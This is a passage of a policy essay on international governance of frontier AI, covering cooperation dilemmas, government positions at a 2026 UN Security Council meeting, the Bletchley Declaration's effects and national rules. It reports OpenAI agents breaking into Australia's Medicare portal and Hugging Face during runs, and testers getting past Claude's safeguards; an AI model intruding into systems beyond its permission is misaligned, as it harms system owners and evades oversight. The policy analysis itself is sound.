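Assurance matters more than punishment here, because no country gains by defecting while the others cooperate. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* raises the same concern alongside free-riding, noting that a country may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will too. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that laboratory experiments suggest people are likely to cooperate in such games, especially if they can communicate and watch what the others do. Summits and shared test results could let governments do both. A promise to act "as appropriate" provides much less assurance, because it gives the others little reason to raise their estimate above 56 percent.

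This version also depends on everyone knowing that all three countries must act. If nobody knows whether it takes one, two or three adopters to avert the harm, and each possibility is equally likely, every additional adopter raises the chance of success by a third. Each country then gives up 5 for an expected gain of 3 (a third of 9), as in the original dilemma.

The same thing happens in experiments. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews games in which groups must invest enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Groups mostly coordinate when they know the threshold at which the danger begins, but coordination collapses when that threshold is uncertain. Even so, an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than none. The uncertainty is severe for frontier AI because nobody has established how capable a model must be to become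 catastrophic, or how many developers would have to hold back to prevent that. Research that reduced this uncertainty could therefore help governments trust each other, even if it did not change any country's view of its own interests.

### Which AI safety tasks need a common duty?

A public good is something everyone can enjoy once it exists, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Barrett's book sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the result. Some depend on the best single effort. If one country builds a system to deflect asteroids, it protects the whole planet, and a country with the means may find this worth doing alone. Others depend on the total effort. Limiting greenhouse gases, for example, depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so Monaco's hardly matter. The rest depend on the weakest effort. Countries can eradicate polio only if every one of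 them does its part.

The first version of the three-country example is a total-effort problem, and the version in which all three must act is a weakest-effort problem. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's table of which goods make enforcement difficult. Enforcement is not normally a problem for best-effort goods. It is a problem for total-effort goods, and for weakest-effort goods unless countries only need to coordinate. This exception matters because the international system is, according to a set of slides by Barrett, "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". Governments have a much better chance of success if they can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem.

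Evaluation science, the study of what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, is mostly a best-effort good, since one team that invents a reliable test can publish it for everyone. AI Impacts puts the technical problems of AI safety in this category, at least when there is no race. Letting each country decide for itself does limited harm here, because a country that contributes nothing does not stop the others from succeeding. Even rivals can work together on such methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. The main risk is that every country waits for another to pay for the research, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a shared international research project partly for that reason.

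Blomquist and colleagues sort some of this work differently. They agree that technical breakthroughs depend on the best single effort, but they class safety assessment standards as total effort, because broad participation is needed to keep developers from moving elsewhere. The disagreement largely disappears once one separates inventing a test from using it. One laboratory can invent a test, but the test protects people from a model only if that model's developer runs it.

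A harder objection is that safety research may also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think governments can share basic testing protocols without this risk, but not evaluation methods that require sophisticated AI reasoning. A government that fears helping a rival may keep its best methods secret, so other governments wouldn't benefit from them.

**Incident warnings** are harder to classify, and neither AI Impacts nor Blomquist and colleagues assign them to a type. A warning about a flaw in a widely used model resembles a best-effort good in that one report can help everyone, but often only one party can give it. In the Medicare case that party was OpenAI, and greater openness by other companies or countries could not have made up for its delay. Blomquist and colleagues classify monitoring systems as a weakest-effort good and compare them to disease surveillance, which has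 to cover the place where an outbreak starts. Warnings seem to fit this model better, though a system covering most developers would still be worth having.

The incentives also resemble the original dilemma. Whoever reports an incident bears the embarrassment and perhaps the legal costs, while much of the benefit goes to others. Leaving each country to report "as appropriate" is therefore likely to produce too few warnings and delay the rest. A common duty to report would be a fairly light burden, and compliance would be easy to check once an incident became known, since the dates of discovery and notification are matters of fact.

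**Limits on dangerous models** are the most contested of the three tasks. Blomquist and colleagues treat unsafe development as a weakest-effort problem, because a failure in one place could endanger everyone. Assurance might be enough if that were the only problem, but AI Impacts uses another of Barrett's categories, "mutual restraint", for goods that exist only as long as countries refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts argues that if governments lead the development of AI far more capable than humans, each might try to capture the benefits for itself.

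The difference matters because a country may gain by holding out. Suppose that, in the version where all three must act, a country could get an advantage worth 6 by racing ahead while the other two held back. It would prefer this to the 4 it would get from joint restraint, even though the harm would then occur. Trust alone cannot solve this, and the others would have good reason to doubt a promise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that countries will sign safety agreements and secretly carry on through classified programmes or private companies.

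On a third view, the danger grows with the number of risky models in use, which would make this a problem of total effort. That fits some kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, where each additional unprotected model gives attackers another tool, but it fits loss of control less well, since one system might be enough to cause the harm. Different limits may therefore belong to different categories, and experts who disagree about the main danger will also disagree about which limits belong where.

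"As appropriate" is too weak for limits on dangerous models under any of these views. If every country must act, it gives each too little assurance that the others will. If efforts add up, it encourages free-riding, and if the problem is restraint, it does nothing to reduce the temptation to race. The views differ on which countries an agreement needs to include. If efforts add up, an agreement among the countries where the largest developers are based would remove much of the risk. But if one reckless developer is enough to cause serious harm, that agreement would protect people only until a developer in another country caught up.

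## What is the case for letting each country decide?

There is a good case for letting each country decide how to make frontier AI safer, but a much weaker one for letting it decide whether to do so at all. Governments have different legal systems and the science is unsettled, but countries could still share a common duty that each meets in its own way. A stronger argument for a clause as loose as "as appropriate" is that rivals would refuse anything stricter, though its strength depends on how much is gained by having them sign.

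### What governments say now

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. France called the meeting during its turn as Council president. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

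The members first heard from people outside government. Yoshua Bengio, by then co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, described a threat "that none can contain alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked for common international standards for assessing frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that Clément Delangue suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models that Delangue runs.

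The United States refused to accept any global control. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His main reason was economic. He said he would not stifle the growth of something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) also reports that he promised America would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice and lead the world safely and responsibly. He also doubted the danger. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) quotes him complaining that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

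Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made a more constitutional argument to the Council. He said that the American people's representatives would make laws for them, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Instead of global rules, he wanted an open, cooperative system built on each country's own infrastructure and capacity, according to the Turkish news agency report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* from Anadolu Ajansı. He warned that even international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken much the same position in the Council a year earlier, which Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* describes with approval.

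As American officials use the word, a country can have "sovereignty" without building everything itself. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries supported the initiative he was presenting.

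China wants more international governance than the United States does, but it also insists on national choice. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that all countries should be able to choose AI technology as they see fit, and warned against forming cliques and making others take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Chinese text in 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) shows that he also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have a greater say, and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. The right to choose that Fu describes is mostly a right to buy from any supplier, including China. A country could keep that right and still accept a rule requiring every model on the market to pass the same safety test.

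Russia came closer to the American position. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports the Russian representative's view that each state should set its own controls to keep humans in charge of AI. India had written respect for national sovereignty into the declaration of the summit it hosted in New Delhi that February.

Other governments asked for less discretion. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that he would seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Before the General Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

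### Whose freedom, and whose protection?

Governments use "sovereignty" to mean both freedom from outside rules, which Kratsios and the Russian representative defended, and the power to protect their own people, including from harm that begins abroad. A government can have the first without the second. Australia was under no foreign direction in June 2026, but an American company's agent broke into its Medicare portal, and Australia could do little about that agent's safeguards.

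Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, when her country and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Interviewers asked her whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, 2026).

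Barbados could use a kill switch of this kind, without international rules, to protect itself against a service that a company sells to Barbadian customers over the internet. The switch would not have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI was using the agent internally, and it would not work against a model that people have already downloaded. Those cases require safeguards where developers train and run the models. A foreign government can secure such safeguards only by agreement with the government there.

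Kratsios's argument has the same gap. American models affect Australians and Barbadians too, but only Americans can vote out the American representatives who regulate AI badly. If laws should be made by people accountable to those the laws affect, purely national rules fall short whenever the effects cross a border. Altman started from a similar premise but reached the opposite conclusion. He told the Council that accountable governments, and not only companies in San Francisco, must shape the most important decisions about AI, and that doing this internationally would require cooperation.

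International law has long recognised that sovereignty includes both a state's control over its own territory and its protection from harm by other states. In the 1930s the United States complained that fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, were damaging farms in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. It awarded damages and set rules for running the smelter. The ruling limited Canada's freedom over a Canadian factory to give the United States protection it could not have secured through its own laws.

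A state does not give up its sovereignty by signing a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, made this point in a 1923 case about the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that a treaty duty to let foreign ships through could not override its rights as a neutral country. The court replied that the power to make such commitments is "an attribute of State sovereignty".

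A binding agreement therefore requires a country to give up some freedom in exchange for some protection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the country, which probably explains the American position better than any legal principle does. A country with many leading developers would have to change much of its own industry's conduct, and protection from foreign models may seem too little in return while its own companies are ahead. Barbados has no such industry to restrain, so it would mostly gain protection. The United States could come to see the exchange differently if a foreign model caused serious damage there, or if American officials began to expect it.

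### What small states ask for

States without AI developers have their own reason to distrust common rules, because countries with developers might write the rules to suit themselves. A treaty could, for example, restrict access to advanced chips or models in the name of safety and so preserve the lead of the countries that already have them. According to allAfrica, Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to give their view on "the rules that affect them". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI that July had never taken part in a discussion on the subject before.

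However, these governments are mainly asking for a say in shaping AI and the means to use it, rather than permission to do as they see fit. The acting prime minister of St Kitts and Nevis, Geoffrey Hanley, wanted small island states to have a meaningful role in shaping AI, according to ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026). Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, asked for their inclusion from the outset and warned that access to AI would mean little without the capacity to use it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Mottley also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for this purpose, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

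High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It would make little sense to give a government with no such team the same duties as the United States.

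That is a good reason to give countries with fewer means lighter duties or help with complying, but a poor reason for a clause that also lets the richest countries decide whether to act. Barbados can hardly use the freedom that "as appropriate" gives it, but it could be greatly affected by how the governments that supervise the main developers use theirs.

### Different laws, uncertain science and national experiments

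Countries make and enforce law in different ways. Some governments can order a company to hand over test results, others need a court's permission, and in a federation the states or provinces may hold part of that power. A treaty that prescribed one procedure would fit some of these systems badly.

The usual answer is to agree on the result and leave the procedure open. A European Union directive, for example, binds each member state to a result but lets it choose the form and methods. Governments could likewise agree that independent testers must examine every frontier model before its release, which one country could require by statute and another through licences. If part of a treaty conflicted with a country's constitution, the government could often attach a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept that part. Other governments would then know what the country had refused,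 which they can't learn from the phrase "as appropriate".

But different legal systems do not need different standards of evidence, so the procedure for a test can vary more than its content. If "testing" means a month of work by outside experts in one country and a questionnaire for the developer in another, the two governments have different duties in practice, even though both agreed to "testing".

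A more serious problem is that the science is uncertain. A treaty that fixed particular tests in 2023 could easily have chosen ones that no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Companies might have concentrated on passing those tests, and governments might have taken false comfort from the results. Amending a treaty can also take years, because each country may have to ratify the new version.

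How much this matters depends on the duty. A ban on models above a certain level of ability requires a view about where the danger begins, which experts disagree on. A duty to report incidents requires much less theory and would produce some of the evidence scientists lack. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Governments can begin with duties like this and put technical details in an annex the parties can revise without renegotiating the treaty.

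Trump and Altman also draw opposite lessons from the uncertainty. Trump considers the danger speculative and the growth real, so for him a mistaken rule would be the worse error. Altman said that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them, which would make uncertainty a reason for a company to hold back. Someone who is unsure which error is worse could still accept the lighter duties, because a requirement to report serious incidents would hardly stop the growth Trump wants.

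One argument for letting each country decide is that countries can learn from each other's policies. If one country licenses developers, another makes them liable for damage and a third relies on voluntary standards, all three can see which approach works. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made the best-known version of this argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single American state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

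This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. If light rules fail in the country where a developer trains its model, people elsewhere may suffer the consequences of an experiment their own governments did not choose. Governments may also relax their rules to keep developers from moving away. Guterres warned against this kind of "race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

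There would also be few real experiments. Gill pointed out that AI models may come from only "a couple of geographies". Many countries can try out rules for using AI in hospitals or schools, but only a handful can try out rules for training frontier models, and two or three cases rarely show which policy made the difference. Other countries would learn little even from these cases unless governments measured the results in the same way and published them. Countries can therefore experiment under a common minimum duty, and the experiments work better if countries also have a duty to report what happened.

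### The advantages of soft law

International relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard defence of soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They argued that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law, and that it is not simply a failed attempt at hard law. They define soft law more broadly than usual, including binding treaties if the rules are vague or if no outside body has the authority to interpret them.

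In their account, soft law is easier to negotiate. When breaking an agreement will have serious consequences, governments check every phrase, plan for unlikely events and often need their parliaments' approval. Soft law also has lower "sovereignty costs", which range from having to accept an unwelcome outcome to losing authority over a whole area of policy. It helps under uncertainty because governments can see how a rule works in practice before they bind themselves to it. It also makes compromise easier between governments that want different levels of commitment.

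Speed matters for a technology that changes within months. The countries at Bletchley agreed on a text about five months after Britain announced the summit, which would be very fast for a treaty. They could also replace that text at the next meeting without any parliament's approval.

Abbott and Snidal considered hard law better in other respects. It makes a promise more credible because breaking the promise has worse consequences, and it can give a court or another body the power to settle disputes and fill gaps in the rules. They also thought weaker states often gain the most from hard law, because clear rules protect them from stronger states, while powerful states have more influence without such rules and would give up more freedom by accepting them. Barbados's requests and America's refusal fit this pattern.

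Soft law is also easy to abandon. In 2023, under President Biden, the United States backed government testing of frontier models. In 2026, Trump's government rejected global governance of AI without first having to withdraw from any agreement. This did not even contradict the Bletchley Declaration, in which the signatories accepted no outside control. A state can usually leave a treaty too, but it often has to give notice and wait, so the others have time to respond.

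Abbott and Snidal's argument from uncertainty also supports precise soft law, which Bletchley did not produce. Governments learn how a rule works by trying it, so it has to be precise enough to try. If they made a non-binding promise to test every new frontier model before its release, they would learn within a year or two whether such testing is practical, how long it takes and what it finds. They could not learn this way from a promise to act "as appropriate", because two governments can keep that promise while doing entirely different things.

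### How much is a rival's signature worth?

Defenders of the Bletchley Declaration said that China would have refused to sign a stricter text, and that a weak agreement with China was better than a strong one without it. Even if China would have refused, the value of its signature depends on what it did differently because it signed.

In a hypothetical example, willing countries host 60 percent of frontier development, a rival hosts 40 percent, and risk is proportional to development. A strict agreement that only the willing countries sign halves the risk from their developers, which removes 30 percent of the total. A loose agreement that everyone signs would have to reduce risk by 30 percent in every country to do as well. But if the rival signs only because the agreement requires nothing of it, its developers carry on as before and its signature removes no risk. To match the strict agreement,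 the willing countries would then have to halve their own risk voluntarily.

If a single reckless developer could cause a disaster, the rival's cooperation would matter far more, and strict terms among the other countries would matter far less. Even then, the rival's signature on an agreement that required nothing of it would not secure that cooperation.

Such a signature can still have indirect value. Officials and scientists who would not otherwise have met may begin to work together, and a shared vocabulary may make a firmer agreement easier to reach later, as happened with the ozone treaties. These hopes are reasonable, but they are predictions about what the rival will do. After a few years, a defender of the loose text should therefore be able to name something the rival did that it had not already planned to do.

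Governments also don't always have to choose between a broad text and a strict one. Britain could have pressed the ten countries behind the testing statement to accept firm duties while keeping China in the Declaration.

Vague wording does not reliably attract rival countries, because a government that dislikes the direction of the talks may refuse even a text that would require nothing of it. The United States declined to sign the non-binding statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. In September 2026 Kratsios objected even to dialogue, which by itself binds nobody, if it drifted towards global governance.

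Negotiators can also make a text acceptable by covering less. Amodei suggested to the Council that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The United States and China had just reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. A narrow agreement leaves most decisions to each country, as the defenders of discretion want, but it can still set exact requirements for governments on its one subject.

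## What did governments do after signing the Bletchley Declaration?

After Bletchley, governments set up public bodies to test AI models and paid for a shared scientific report on the risks. The summit plausibly caused both, but it had much less to do with governments' binding rules on frontier AI. Lawmakers in the European Union, China, South Korea and California had started work on their rules before the summit, and Britain, the host, had passed none by 2025. The Declaration also did little to help in the Medicare case, where apparently nobody had a duty to tell Australia about the breach sooner.

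### Telling cause from coincidence

The change test is hard to apply to the Declaration because many other events were pushing governments in the same direction in 2023. ChatGPT had brought AI to voters' attention. The White House had secured safety promises from the leading AI companies in July, and the G7 published a code of conduct for developers two days before the summit.

Dates are the most reliable evidence of whether the Declaration led to a law. A law proposed in 2021 cannot have originated at a summit in 2023, although the summit may have changed its contents. Borrowed wording is weaker evidence because it shows that the drafters had read the Declaration, but not that they would have written a different law without it.

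Comparing the signatories with similar countries that did not sign would be ideal, but it is difficult because Britain had invited most of the countries with large AI industries. However, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which were not at Bletchley, both passed general AI laws in late 2025, so a country did not have to sign the Declaration to start regulating.

The Declaration's effects are also hard to separate from those of the summit itself. Ministers who are about to attend a summit want something to announce there, whatever the final statement contains. Some of the best evidence for Bletchley's influence is therefore evidence that summits prompt governments to act, and it would be just as strong if the Declaration had been worded differently.

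### The safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute began before the Declaration, as a taskforce on frontier AI that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute at the time of the summit.

The American institute has a stronger link to the summit. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, the day of the Declaration. The government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, and Congress provided about $10 million for its first year. But President Biden had signed an executive order two days earlier that gave the same agency much of the same work, so the government would probably have created a similar body anyway.

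Other signatories followed over the next two years. Japan opened an institute in February 2024 and South Korea in November. Canada announced one in April 2024 and founded it that November, with a budget of CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. France created one on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted the Paris summit. The summits are the best explanation for these institutes, because the countries had no comparable body before Bletchley and copied a model that Britain had promoted there. The EU's AI Office, founded in May 2024, does similar work, but its main job is to enforce the EU's AI Act, so the EU would have needed it even without the summits.

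The institutes then formed a network, launched at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, to build on the statement of intent that governments had made in Seoul that May (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly the same group had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, but Kenya was new, and Germany and Italy were represented only through the EU. China has never been a member.

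A country did not need an institute to join, since the mission statement also covers "government mandated offices". Australia was a founding member a year before it announced its own institute. Members could also decide for themselves what an institute is for. CFG, a European think tank, noted that they had agreed to promote the "safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", but that each could decide what this meant in practice.

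### What the joint tests found

In the network's first joint exercise, presented in San Francisco, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. Small differences in method changed the scores. A second exercise, published in June 2025, covered ten languages and found that models' safeguards tended to be somewhat less effective outside English. In a third, the following month, the institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and skill at cyberattacks. They said they were mainly interested in how to run such tests, rather than in how these agents scored.

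This work was useful, and no institute could have done it as well alone. It also shows how new the field still was. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, neither government can simply accept the other's test in place of its own.

Britain and the United States went further together. In late 2024, their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The American testers got past Claude's safeguards in most of their attempts, using methods that were already public. Anthropic and OpenAI had given access voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to delay a release. The tests are still the clearest example of two signatories jointly doing the kind of testing that the testing statement had described.

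In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain would coordinate the network. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, treated the new name as part of a trend. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as before, including the United States, whose government was by then far more sceptical of AI safety than the one that had helped found the network.

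The network has continued under its new name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, from Britain's AISI, reports a later meeting in Seoul and a shared document on good practice. But the members have chosen to focus on the science of measurement, the task that least requires shared obligations. They have not agreed which of them must test a given model or what should happen if it fails.

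### The International AI Safety Report

Of everything governments did after Bletchley, the scientific report is the easiest to credit to the summit, because countries commissioned it there and nobody else was planning one like it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio led about 100 experts who worked on the first full report, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries (including China), the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies.

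The International AI Safety Report's effect on decisions is hard to trace, but California offers one example. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report drew on the International AI Safety Report and its division of the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The legislature based a new law on the experts' advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. A document commissioned at Bletchley therefore contributed to a binding rule less than two years later, although California was not a party to the Declaration and the US federal government had turned against such rules.

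### The national rules

The table compares the main rules on frontier AI in six jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | First proposed | Main rule | Does it cite the summit? | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | April 2021 | AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | No, but it repeats a phrase from the Declaration | Yes |
| United States (federal) | Before the summit | Executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Only in the accompanying fact sheet | Yes, though perhaps later |
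| California | September 2023 | Law on large frontier developers, in effect from January 2026 | No, but its expert basis drew on the International AI Safety Report | Probably |
| United Kingdom | July 2024 | None by 2025, only a promise to legislate | No law to cite it | Not applicable |
| China | April 2023 | Rules on public generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | No, they are older | Yes |
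| South Korea | Before February 2023 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | No | Yes, though perhaps with weaker duties for the largest models |

The **European Union** has the most demanding rules. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than a certain amount of computing power, has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. EU governments and the European Parliament had both proposed rules for general-purpose models before the summit, so it probably didn't persuade the EU that it needed a law. The summit did help the EU describe the danger. When negotiators finished the text in December 2023, one of its introductory paragraphs listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that "international approaches" had identified, and the same phrase appears in the Bletchley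 Declaration.

The Declaration also did not stop signatories from resisting the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, a few weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The proposal failed, but adopting it would not have breached the Declaration.

In the **United States**, Biden's order required developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. He signed it two days before the summit. The White House said in its fact sheet that the order supported the British summit. The summit may have affected the signing date, but officials had been working on the order for months.

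California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most serious incidents to the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it, published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, seven weeks before Bletchley. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

The **United Kingdom** is the strongest evidence against crediting the Declaration with national laws. Sunak's government argued in early 2024 that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but that it was too soon to legislate. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had not yet introduced these requirements, and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. They also thought Britain had limited influence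 abroad because it lacks America's hold over the industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight.

China's rules require companies to assess the security of generative AI services before offering them to the public, and much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. The rules do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would exclude most internal research on frontier models.

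**South Korea's** parliament merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act in December 2024. A committee had approved an earlier version in February 2023. The final Act also requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. South Korea had hosted the second summit seven months before the vote, so this part of the Act is the most likely to reflect some influence from the summits.

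These dates do not prove that the Declaration had no effect. It may have helped ministers defend a law they already wanted, or kept a bill from stalling. But outsiders cannot see those effects, and anyone who relies on them should be able to name a minister or a bill that the Declaration helped.

### Changes of direction

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the duty to report large training runs and test results. The order he signed three days later contained no such duty. The United States had announced its AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit, and in June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it was also to study rival countries' AI and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of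 American technology by foreign governments.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute had worked mostly on frontier risks from the start and it continued to test models.

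The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, where a poor system can harm people even if it isn't advanced. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun.

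Of these changes, only the American one removed a binding duty specific to frontier AI. A stronger agreement would have been most useful for preventing that change. Biden had imposed the duty by executive order, which his successor could cancel with a signature, and the Declaration gave the other 27 countries and the EU no grounds to object.

### Who had to tell Australia?

The Medicare breach is a good test of what the Declaration achieved, because both governments had signed it and the harm crossed a border in the way the signatories had described.

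OpenAI's agent got in through the portal's public reporting page. In an email quoted by Information Age, the company said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept any access to the system.

The breach took place on 19 June 2026, Canberra time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days after that. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to understand risks of this kind, heard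 of the incident nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

None of the rules that one might expect to apply seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia:

- **The Bletchley texts** only encourage developers to be open, and the testing plan did not extend to a model in internal use.
- **Australian cybersecurity law** contains a 72-hour deadline, but Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, explains that it runs from the payment of a ransom. Nobody paid one.
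- **Australian privacy and infrastructure law** puts the duty on whoever holds the data or runs the system. Here that was the Australian government itself.
- **California's law** applied to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. But it covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the reports go to a state office.
- **The EU's AI Act** requires reports of serious incidents to European authorities. A minor intrusion in Australia, by a model that was not on the European market, was almost certainly outside it.

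*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but does not find that the company missed a legal deadline. It recommends that the government consider making such disclosures mandatory and setting a time limit for them.

A reporting deadline would have had a limited effect. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. Most of the delay came before OpenAI found the incident in its own records, and only a duty to monitor agents while they are running would have shortened that part.

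The Australian government also caused some of the delay. According to the review, it had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but not for recognising a new kind of incident. Officials at first handled the email as a report of a software flaw, so the wider questions about an AI company's conduct reached ministers late.

### What Australia did next

The sequence of events in Australia is unusually good evidence of what prompts a government to act. In April 2026, two and a half years after signing the Declaration, the Australian Government (2026) said in its reply to a Senate committee on AI that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. On 10 November, less than two months after learning of the breach, it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator.

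Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Ministers explicitly linked the plan to the breach. The breach may have accelerated a law that was already on the way, since Information Age says it gave the government "more fuel" to legislate, but until then the Declaration had not led even to an announcement of such a law.

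So far, Australia's measures are plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws are expected from 2027.

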